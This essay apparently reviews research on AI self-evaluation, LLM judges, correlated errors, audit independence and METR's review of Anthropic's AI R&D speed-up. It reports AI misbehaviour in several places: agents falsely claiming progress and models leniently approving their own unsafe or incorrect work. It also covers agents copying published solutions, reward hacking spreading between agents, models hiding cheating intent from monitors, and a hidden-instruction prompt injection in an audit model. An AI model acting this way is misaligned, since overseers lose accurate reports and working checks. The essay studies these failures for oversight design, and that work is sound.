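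The evidence of bias was weaker on other tests. On tests of simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, only two judges showed a statistically significant bias. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by people, GPT-5 was about 1.5 times as likely to overrate itself as to overrate unrelated models. Both Llama 4 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated themselves somewhat more harshly. HealthBench has no answer key for these verdicts, so the researchers compared them with the majority view of five other judges. By that standard, GPT-5 overstated its own score by about four points, which could change the ranking of closely matched models.

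The study with the newest models also concerns medicine. In autumn 2026, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions that American doctors had asked at work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written them. To hold the quality of the answer constant, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

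All eight judges favoured themselves, by an average of 1.22 places. The first two columns of figures below follow from the win rates and differences in the paper.

| Model | Average rank from itself | Average rank from the other judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
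| Qwen3.5-122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

Ansari and colleagues point out that the size of the models' biases does not follow the quality of their answers. Claude Opus 5 had the best answers but only the fourth-largest bias. However, the other judges already ranked its answers second on average, so it could hardly have ranked them more than one place higher. The four models with the best answers also had the four largest biases. Eight models are too few to establish a trend, but there is no sign in these results that self-preference is fading.

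The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion about whether a model favors its own work. When the judges scored answers out of five, GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the other judges did, yet it ranked its own answer above a competitor's 94% of the time. A judge can produce both results if it scores all answers harshly but still prefers its own.

It's harder to say whether these judges were wrong. The other seven models' judgments don't establish which answers are right, and doctors have not finished reviewing the answers. Two doctors who disagree about when to order a scan would each prefer an answer that reflected their own view, and not necessarily out of vanity. Similarly, a model may rate its own answers highly because they reflect its medical opinions. Even then, a hospital choosing between models would have a problem, because the ranking would depend on which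 model did the judging.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Chen and colleagues reported that models were less likely to favor their own wrong answers if they reasoned step by step before giving a verdict, and less likely still if developers had trained them to reason at length. This would be encouraging, since current models reason this way much more than those of early 2025 did.

Later work has not consistently confirmed that reasoning reduces self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues added their control for difficulty, reasoning helped some models, but the Qwen models seemed to become more biased. Yang and colleagues found that asking a judge to explain itself first sometimes increased its bias slightly. Making judges compare two answers one criterion at a time, on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, worked better, reducing the bias of four strongly biased models by an average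 of 31.5%. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning did not reduce self-preference on their instruction-following tests.

Longer reasoning could help a model catch an arithmetic error, since it can work through the problem again. It should help less with a mistaken belief, since the model may reason from the same belief each time.

### Judging what it has just done

All these experiments compare a model's answer with someone else's, but an agent often has to judge a single piece of work it has just finished, such as a change to a program. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues studied this situation in *Self-Attribution Bias* (March 2026), testing models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, up to Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.

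Khullar and colleagues asked models to rate the same work in two settings. In one, the work appeared in a new conversation as something the user had supplied. In the other, it appeared as the model's own earlier turn, followed by a request to rate it. Models tended to rate the work as safer and more correct when it appeared as their own turn. The researchers call this self-attribution bias.

Models were most lenient toward their own work when it was incorrect or unsafe. In a coding test, a model working in a new conversation rated a correct change higher than an incorrect one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when it wrote the change and then rated it in a follow-up, and to 89% when it did both in one response, mainly because it rated incorrect changes higher. In another test, hidden instructions in a program had led the model to write insecure code. In one setting, the model was five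 times as likely to approve that code when it appeared as its own work. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 after leaking them itself.

Telling a model that it had written the work made little difference. Average ratings usually stayed within half a point out of ten, whether the label named the model itself, another model or nobody. Similarly, when Ansari and colleagues showed judges the models' names, self-preference fell only slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. So the bias does not seem to come from seeing its own name on the work. Instead, the model may treat its earlier turns as something like a commitment and continue in line with them.

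This is some of the clearest evidence that the judge's position matters, because the model's skill and the work stayed the same and only the work's place in the conversation changed. But the remedy Khullar and colleagues suggest is much smaller than an independent evaluator. They suggest having the same model judge the work in a new conversation, without the earlier turns.

Their results also show how a developer could miss the bias. It was strongest when models rated work they had produced themselves, and in the coding tests it often vanished when the researchers inserted another model's work into the earlier turn. A developer who tested a self-check on a fixed set of examples would therefore overestimate how well it works in use. The tests were short and simple, though, and not every model showed the bias in every setting. The bias could be stronger or weaker in an agent that has been working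 for hours.

### Agents that report progress

A long-running agent may have to judge its own progress repeatedly. Park and Choi (2026) studied this in a small pilot in July 2026, described in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* A frontier model repeatedly edited a website to persuade more visitors to sign up. A simulator, which the agent could not access, calculated the number of sign-ups from features of the site such as text length, page size and the number of steps.

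The agent reported an improvement in all 54 rounds, but sign-ups had stayed the same or fallen in 56% of them. When the system accepted the agent's reports, later changes undid some of the earlier gains, and the site ended up 19% below its best result.

A separate judge did not solve the problem. Park and Choi gave a stronger model the full text of the site, the latest changes and its own past verdicts, and told it to reject any change that lacked good evidence. Of the changes it accepted, 44% made the site worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. But on a different task, where the finished work itself showed whether the agent had succeeded, the same judge stopped accepting false progress.

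The agent's mistakes may therefore not have come from bias in its own favour. Neither the agent nor the judge could see the sign-ups, and a human web designer without visitor data might have guessed wrong too. It is more worrying that the agent reported success every time, because its reports gave no way to tell good changes from bad ones. Checking each change against the simulator worked better, even when the agent learned only whether the system had accepted the change. This was one task with simulated visitors, but it shows why having a second model judge the work may help little if that model sees only what the first one wrote.

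Outside evidence can also mislead if the agent finds a way around the test. NIST (2025), the US government's standards agency, warned in December that agents sometimes cheat on evaluations. An agent that can search the internet may find a published solution instead of solving the problem. When NIST searched the records of its past tests, it found that GPT-5 and an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had done this on a set of cybersecurity challenges.

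NIST expects cheating could become a bigger threat if more capable models also get better at finding new ways to cheat. It recommends that evaluators examine the record of how an agent solved each task, using AI tools to help search it. An outside evaluator who looked only at the final score would count a copied solution as a success.

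## What is a check worth when the worker improves?

How a check's value changes as the worker improves depends on the worker's error rate, the quality of the check, the stakes and the cost of checking. If there are almost no errors left to catch, even an excellent checker is a waste of money. A lenient checker can be worth using if the errors it does catch are serious enough.

### The value of catching errors

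If a check exists only to catch errors, its average value per task is:

net value = error rate × (1 − miss rate) × harm − cost

The error rate is the share of tasks the worker gets wrong. The miss rate is the share of those errors that the checker fails to catch. Harm is the average loss when an error gets through, and cost is the price of one check in the same units. The table uses invented figures to follow one check as the worker improves.

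| Situation | Error rate | Miss rate | Harm | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original worker | 10% | 20% | 1,000 | 5 | 75 |
| Better worker | 1% | 20% | 1,000 | 5 | 3 |
| Better worker, errors harder to spot | 1% | 60% | 1,000 | 5 | −1 |
| The same, with higher stakes | 1% | 60% | 10,000 | 5 | 35 |

When the worker becomes ten times as reliable, the check loses 96% of its value, because it catches a tenth as many errors for the same cost. If the remaining errors are also harder to spot, the check costs more than it saves. It becomes valuable again if people give the better worker tasks where an error does ten times as much harm.

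This is a problem for the argument for separate evaluation. Even the weak claim that a separate check never becomes worthless is false for a check that only catches errors. Such a check is worth running only while the error rate is above cost ÷ ((1 − miss rate) × harm). With a cost of 5, a harm of 1,000 and a miss rate of 20%, the threshold is 1 error in 160 tasks. Raising the miss rate to 60% moves it to 1 in 80, and also raising the harm to 10,000 moves it to 1 in 800.

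The formula also leaves out false alarms, which become a bigger problem as the worker improves. Suppose the checker wrongly rejects 5% of correct work. In 1,000 tasks with a 10% error rate, it would flag 80 errors and 45 correct results. With a 1% error rate, it would flag 8 errors and about 50 correct results, so about six in seven flags would be false. If each false alarm cost 50 to sort out, the net value of 3 in the table would fall to about 0.5.

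*When Should Users Check?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for tasks with many steps, such as editing an image. It models how often a person should stop to check an AI agent's work. When each step has at most a 70% chance of being right, the best schedule has a check after nearly every step. The number of checks falls quickly above 80%, and at 99% only a final check remains. That check still matters because small risks add up. If each step has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, a 20-step task has an 18% chance of at least one error.

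An average error rate can hide the tasks where a check is worth most. *The Checking Problem* (2026) tested AI models on the work of regulated firms. One open model was right 93% of the time across all the work but only 32% of the time on reconciling statements, where it had to find the size of any discrepancy. Someone who saw only the average might stop checking the reconciliations. The paper also argues that the commercially relevant figure is the share of the output that a person still has to inspect. A reviewer can choose which answers to inspect only if the tool reports how confident it is in each one. The reviewer can then start with the least confident answers and may be able to skip the rest.

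### Harder errors and shorter checks

The jump in the miss rate from 20% to 60% is invented, but language models can show a similar one. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems with known answers and then judge one another's solutions. Qwen2.5-72B missed 32% of the wrong maths solutions from a fairly weak model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

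The comparison covered only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the difference doesn't come from giving the stronger model different problems. Weak models tended to make obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models tended to make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it, so the solution looked sound.

If the weak model made errors on 10% of tasks and the strong one on 1%, then with these miss rates and the harm and cost from the first row of the table, the check would have a net value of 63 for the weak model and −3.3 for the strong one. A better checker might not fix this. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o added little more than the small model Qwen2.5-7B when the solver was strong. But these are old models, and they checked the work only by reading and reasoning about it. A checker that could run a calculation might have caught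 more.

People may also check less as AI improves, and this can be rational. In the *Counting the Bandages* (2026) model, reviewers spend less time on work they expect to contain fewer errors. Suppose every five minutes of checking halves the number of errors left, and further checking isn't worth the time once the error rate falls to 1%. The reviewer checks for 15 minutes if the AI starts with an 8% error rate, 10 minutes if it starts at 4%, and 5 minutes if it starts at 2%. In each case, 1% of the finished work is wrong.

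Over this range, a better AI saves the reviewer time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate. The work improves only when the AI's error rate falls below 1% and the reviewer stops checking. The exact result depends on how quickly extra checking uncovers errors, and under other assumptions the final error rate drifts up or down. But the model suggests that making output easier to verify, for example by adding sources or tests, would improve accuracy more than a better AI would. It also predicts that reviewers who overestimate the AI will finish sooner and miss more errors.

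### When the checker makes the same mistakes

How many errors a checker misses depends partly on whether it fails on the same cases as the worker. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, express this with a standard formula from probability. If the worker, A, misses a fault with probability pA and the checker, B, misses it with probability pB, then:

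Pr(both miss) = pA·pB + ρ√(pA(1 − pA)·pB(1 − pB))

The product pA·pB is the chance that both would miss the fault if their errors were unrelated. The rest is the extra chance added by correlated errors. The correlation ρ is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always miss exactly the same faults. The table shows the result when each misses 10% of faults. The last column uses the earlier harm of 1,000 and cost of 5.

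| Correlation (ρ) | Both miss | Share of the worker's errors that the checker misses | Net value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 85 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% | 40 |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | −5 |

The checker is equally skilled in all three rows, but its value ranges from 85 to less than nothing.

Correlation between the worker's and checker's errors matters more as models improve. Suppose both error rates fall from 10% to 1%. If the errors are independent, the chance that both miss a fault falls a hundredfold, to 0.01%. If the correlation stays at 0.5, that chance falls only elevenfold, to about 0.5%. The checker is then right 99% of the time but still misses about half of the worker's errors. As long as the two have equal error rates, the share of the worker's errors that the checker misses can't fall below the correlation, however much both improve.

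Software engineers ran into this problem long before language models. Some safety-critical systems run several separately written programs and act on the majority result, assuming the programs won't all fail at once. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1984 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a program that decides whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests before being included in the experiment.

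Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more tests. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, more than one would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed on two of those tests.

Some of the students made the same subtle mistakes on the difficult parts of the problem, even though they were capable and wrote their own programs. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. These shared faults occurred in programs from both universities.

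The experiment covered one small program. Knight and Leveson concluded that a system with several versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that extra versions are useless. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that very reliable workers will make unrelated mistakes.

A check can even make results worse. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models a group of AI workers that vote on each case. In 10% of cases, something misleads the whole group, and each worker is then wrong 80% of the time. The majority vote is wrong in 11.57% of all cases. A checker that is wrong in 2% of ordinary cases but in every misleading one would raise the error rate slightly, to 11.80%, if it decided every case. A checker that was wrong in 2% of both kinds of case would reduce the error rate to 2%.

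### How many opinions does a panel give?

Developers sometimes use a panel of LLM judges in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. Another formula, borrowed from survey sampling, estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth. For *n* judges with an average correlation of ρ between their errors:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine uncorrelated judges provide nine independent votes. If the correlation between judges is 0.5, those nine provide the equivalent of only 1.8 independent votes, and adding more judges can't raise that above 2.

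Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. More judges with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6.

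The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member, Qwen3-32B, 71.8%. On two other sets of sentences, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have reached about 94% on the first set. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of such gaps.

Some of these shared errors may not be errors, because Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about, and a model can reasonably differ from the majority on those. But the panel was also worth only about two votes on a different task, choosing the better of two AI responses.

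Agreement among the judges was also weaker evidence than it looked. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. This makes it risky to check only the cases where judges disagree. In a version of the *Selective Verification* model with a stronger shared failure, unanimous votes were wrong 24% of the time, about twice the rate for all votes. Checking only the closest votes left more errors than checking the same number of cases at random.

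Two panels with the same number of effective votes can differ in how many faults get past every reviewer. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate this for nine reviewers who each miss 10% of faults, with a correlation of about 0.44. If the reviewers are correlated because certain faults are bound to be missed by all of them, 4.6% of faults get past all nine. If they are correlated because some faults are simply harder than others, the figure could be as low as 0.9%. Adding reviewers will eventually catch the hard faults, but not the ones every reviewer is bound to miss. Comparing reviewers in pairs can't distinguish these two cases.

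### Are models' mistakes becoming more alike?

Evidence suggests that models' errors become more correlated as the models improve, which can make them less useful as checks on each other. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected from random choice. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

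Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models, with more capable models making more similar mistakes. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. They also adjusted for the agreement that accurate models would show by chance.

If that continues, the correlation will rise as the error rates fall, and each model will catch a smaller share of the others' errors. But both studies used models that are now old. Goel and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions and don't know what causes the trend, although harder questions seem to explain little of it. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a newer comparison of models from six laboratories, also found an average correlation of 0.43 between their results.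 It covered only 41 questions, and the paper warns against relying on the exact figure.

Shared mistakes also distort judges' grades. Goel and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored higher, with 51% correct to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. So the familiar self-preference problem extends to models that resemble the judge.

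A judge that relies on its own answers will also underrate any worker more accurate than itself. Kim and colleagues point out that such a judge marks a right answer as wrong whenever its own answer is wrong. Its false alarms will therefore become more common as the worker's lead in accuracy grows.

### Does a different model help?

Even if models are becoming more alike, a different model may still be a better checker than the one that did the work. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* with 37 models on nine sets of problems, including maths, Sudoku and science questions. They measured how much accuracy would improve if a model kept trying until the checker accepted an answer. For example, if a model gets 60% of problems right and 75% of the answers the checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points.

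The gains were largest when the checker came from a different model family, smaller when it came from the same family, and smallest when the model checked itself. Training in step-by-step reasoning made the Qwen models better at checking models from other families but less useful at checking themselves.

One reason may be that reasoning models already check their work as they go, which leaves few errors for another self-check to catch. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This partly supports the opposing view, since better models seem to have made one kind of separate check unnecessary by doing it themselves.

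The advantage of using a checker from a different model family may be smaller than it looks. Lu and colleagues averaged each checker's results over all the models in other families, many of them weaker than the checker, and Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models' errors are easier to catch. A model checking itself always checks a model of equal ability. But Lu and colleagues also found that, among pairs from different families, the gain was smaller when the two models wrote more similar solutions, which suggests that being different helps in itself.

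Combining two kinds of checker may work better than using either alone. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared reviews by the same model in a fresh session with reviews by a different model. The fresh session did better on code, and the different model on documents. One review of each kind found 56.7% of the known errors, while two fresh sessions of the same model found 42.7%. The study covered 900 sessions, but a single AI model wrote all the material, in Korean, and only three models reviewed it, so the best mix could differ elsewhere.

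The value of a check also depends on the task. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most with maths and logic. Anyone can confirm that a completed Sudoku is right without being able to solve one, but confirming a fact usually takes the same knowledge as stating it. The blogger henryaj, in *You've got it*, makes a related point about machines that watch over people. A radar that warns a pilot about the ground differs from the pilot in kind rather than skill and watches for one thing, whereas two copies of a language model apply the same standard of good work.

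The same concern applies to tests of finished systems. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) argues that holding back test questions during development isn't enough to make the final evaluation fair if the judge that guided development, or a closely related one, also grades the final test. Any systematic error in that judge would have shaped the system and would then inflate its score.

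### Mistakes that spread

Models can also acquire correlated errors by working together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. An agent could act honestly, by submitting a correct program that failed or by reporting the faulty test, or dishonestly, by making its program return the wrong answer the test expected.

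When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A developer who tested each agent alone would have greatly underestimated how often they cheated as a group.

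A check is worth more because an accepted cheat does harm beyond its own task. Rejecting the cheat doesn't fully prevent that harm, though. When an AI reviewer read each submission, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. After an honest teammate's warning, 20% of agents cheated if nobody had yet ruled on the earlier cheat, compared with 82% if the record showed it had already been accepted.

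The effect did not appear in every model or on every problem. Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time, even when it could see an accepted cheat. The cheating in the large networks also didn't carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

### Grading independence on three scales

An auditor can be independent of a company and still use the company's AI model, or rely on records that the company could have changed. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore propose three separate grades, each from 0 to 3:

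- **Who controls the auditor** (organisational independence). Self-review gets 0, another team in the same organisation 1, an outside firm paid by the audited party 2, and an auditor whom a third party appoints and pays 3.
- **What the auditor's AI shares with the system it audits** (a stand-in for error independence). The same model and tools get 0, and a different version of the model gets 1. A different vendor's model and tools get 2. The top grade requires models from several vendors or fixed rules that anyone can rerun, and a separate source of data.
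- **Who could have altered the records** (evidence independence). The AI agent's own account gets 0, and logs that the provider controls get 1. Records that reveal any later tampering get 2, and records that the provider couldn't have fabricated in the first place get 3.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so an auditor that uses the same model as the agent it audits gets 0, even if a regulator appointed it.

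To see how much the grades might matter, Ghanem and Al-Bander modelled audits of an AI agent that matches invoices to purchase orders. The table shows the estimated chance that an audit would find and report each of two kinds of fault that the agent had missed or could not reveal. In the first, a supplier's note contains a hidden instruction that stops the agent from flagging a problem. In the second, a staff member changes the logs afterwards.

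| Audit | Grades (control, AI, records) | Hidden instruction | Altered logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, tamper-evident records | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 90% |
| Internal team, different AI, best records | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 60% |
| Regulator's auditor, different AI, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 85.9% | 0% |
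| Regulator's auditor, different AI, best records | 3, 3, 3 | 85.9% | 100% |

These percentages come from assumptions, and nobody has measured them in real audits. The 5.9% is a 9.9% chance that the second agent catches the fault, multiplied by an assumed 60% chance that an internal team reports what it finds. The 9.9% follows from assuming that 90% of the second agent's misses have the same cause as the first agent's. Other plausible values give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The zeros for altered logs follow from the rule that an auditor can't detect a change that leaves no trace.

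In this model, an internal team with a different AI finds far more hidden instructions than an outside firm with the same one. This is a useful warning that an outside firm may not be enough, but the result depends on the internal team reporting most of what it finds. The model also leaves out what happens after the report. At Bristol, for example, Stephen Bolsin reported the deaths for years to people who did not act.

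The grade for shared components is an imperfect guide to shared errors. Knight and Leveson's students wrote their programs separately and still made the same mistakes. A log that can't be forged can still mislead if it covers only part of what happened, so Ghanem and Al-Bander also ask auditors to state what each record leaves out.

### Deterrence

Some checks are valuable because people know about them. A company that weighs up the odds will cut a corner only if it expects to gain by doing so. To deter it, a check must satisfy:

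probability of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

Suppose that skipping a safety test saves a company 100 and the penalty for getting caught is 1,000. To deter the company, the probability of detection has to exceed 10%. An inspector who misses 20% of skipped tests would need to inspect just over one case in eight, and one who misses 60% would need to inspect just over one in four. This is why the pollution auditors in Gujarat could become more honest when engineers repeated only a fifth of their readings.

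The value of deterrence doesn't depend on how often the worker makes honest mistakes, so it can remain even when the worker becomes much more skilled. It is also easy to overlook, because a check that deters cheating very well finds almost none, and its records then make it seem unnecessary. The first formula should use the error rate that would exist without the check, which nobody can observe while the check is in place.

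It is less clear whether deterrence works on AI models. In one of Vaid's experiments, the shared record included a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat and penalised the agent responsible. Adding this line reduced copying from 96% to 68%. The agents may have responded to the penalty, or they may have inferred from the line that cheating wasn't acceptable. Penalties during training can also backfire. Vaid cites earlier research in which developers penalised models for revealing an intention to cheat, and the models kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in their written reasoning.

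### Proving that a worker is reliable

Checks also tell people how reliable the worker is, and this takes more checking as the worker improves. If a model's true error rate is *p*, the chance that it completes *n* tasks in a row without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below *p*, this chance has to be 5% or less. The number of error-free tasks required is therefore:

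n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), or roughly 3 ÷ p

Showing that a model makes fewer than 1 error in 1,000 tasks takes about 3,000 checked tasks with no errors. Showing fewer than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. At the earlier cost of 5 per check, the weaker claim would cost 15,000 to support and the stronger one 150,000. If the sample contained one error, the weaker claim would need about 4,700 checked tasks instead of 3,000.

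These figures assume the checker misses nothing. If it misses 60% of errors, 3,000 clean results show only that the error rate is below about 1 in 400. They also assume the sample represents the work the model will do, and that the model stays the same. A company that checked 100 tasks a day would need a month to support the weaker claim and ten months to support the stronger one, and it would have to start again if the developer replaced the model in the meantime.

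Some claims about reliability need even more evidence. *The Verification Tax* (2026) studies calibration, which is whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A useful test of calibration has to become more precise as errors become rarer, so the number of checked answers it needs grows at least with the square of the improvement. If the error rate falls tenfold, the test needs about a hundred times as many. The paper also proves that no method can guarantee a good estimate of calibration without some answers that people already know to be right. Using an LLM judge or asking the model the same question several times can't replace those answers.

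## Can AI companies be trusted to evaluate their own models?

A company that evaluates its own model makes many choices that outsiders can't see, such as which tests to run, which version of the model to test, and how to describe a result close to a limit. In 2026 some developers began letting outside evaluators examine those choices. The most detailed public case is about how much Anthropic's models are speeding up the company's own research.

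AI that helps build its successor could leave people less time to find and fix dangerous behaviour. Anthropic therefore included a threshold for such AI in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing serious risks. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold's two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause of the increase. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, but was giving a personal view.

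### The August risk report

Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

The private version was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But the private version also called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR, which read both versions, calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

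The public wording was accurate if the figure was 1.97, but the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. A reader of the public report would have thought Anthropic was below the threshold, while a reader of the private one would have known it might not be.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low. METR disagreed about whether those models had already crossed the warning threshold, finding it plausible that they had.

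### METR's own estimate

METR published a longer study on the same day, 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

METR also saw scores for unreleased models and the dates when most employees could start using them. An outsider who follows only public launches would miss a model that is already helping with research inside the company. But METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

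Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Analysis of the index | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
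|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% range for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate using models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The 95% range covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about task difficulty. METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

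None of these ranges can show whether Anthropic had passed a threshold of two. Someone has to decide how to act on an uncertain estimate, and a company's interests can affect its judgment even if it reports every number honestly.

The cause of the acceleration is uncertain too. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't explain it, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

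Staff also rated their own speed-up in informal polls, voting with emoji. On average they said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight, and the figure sounds hard to reconcile with a doubling of progress. But Cotra argues that the two are compatible:

1. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more computing power for training. If algorithms account for all of the acceleration, they have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.
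2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only the work speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
3. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so after several months the necessary speed-up might be about 10 times.

The calculation depends on simple assumptions, and Cotra calls the result very uncertain. It shows only that the staff's answer isn't absurd, not that it's right.

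### Anthropic's change of position

In early November, Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic wrote in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

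The policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress, so Anthropic could accept that it had met the threshold without accepting that its current models alone met it. METR's work may have influenced the decision, but the earlier filing suggests that Anthropic was already close to making it.

METR's main contribution was to tell the public how close Anthropic's figures were to the threshold. It could do this only because Anthropic had shared the private report and allowed METR to describe it.

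### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's publications. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

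METR could state its main conclusions and disclose which depended on redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. But readers can't see METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the speed-up. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they also can't see its analysis of what might slow progress down. That analysis matters a great deal for predicting what happens next.

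Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. Both reasons may be genuine. If publishing a method for faster AI research would encourage a race, secrecy could make the public safer, but it would also protect Anthropic's lead. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered. METR wrote that the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

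Even METR's evidence was not fully independent, because Anthropic controlled the records METR relied on and could refuse individual requests. METR also had free access to Anthropic's AI, which it used mostly to analyse data. If the AI made mistakes when analysing Anthropic's records, METR might have repeated them. There is no sign that this happened, but the evaluation depended on Anthropic more than METR's legal independence suggests.

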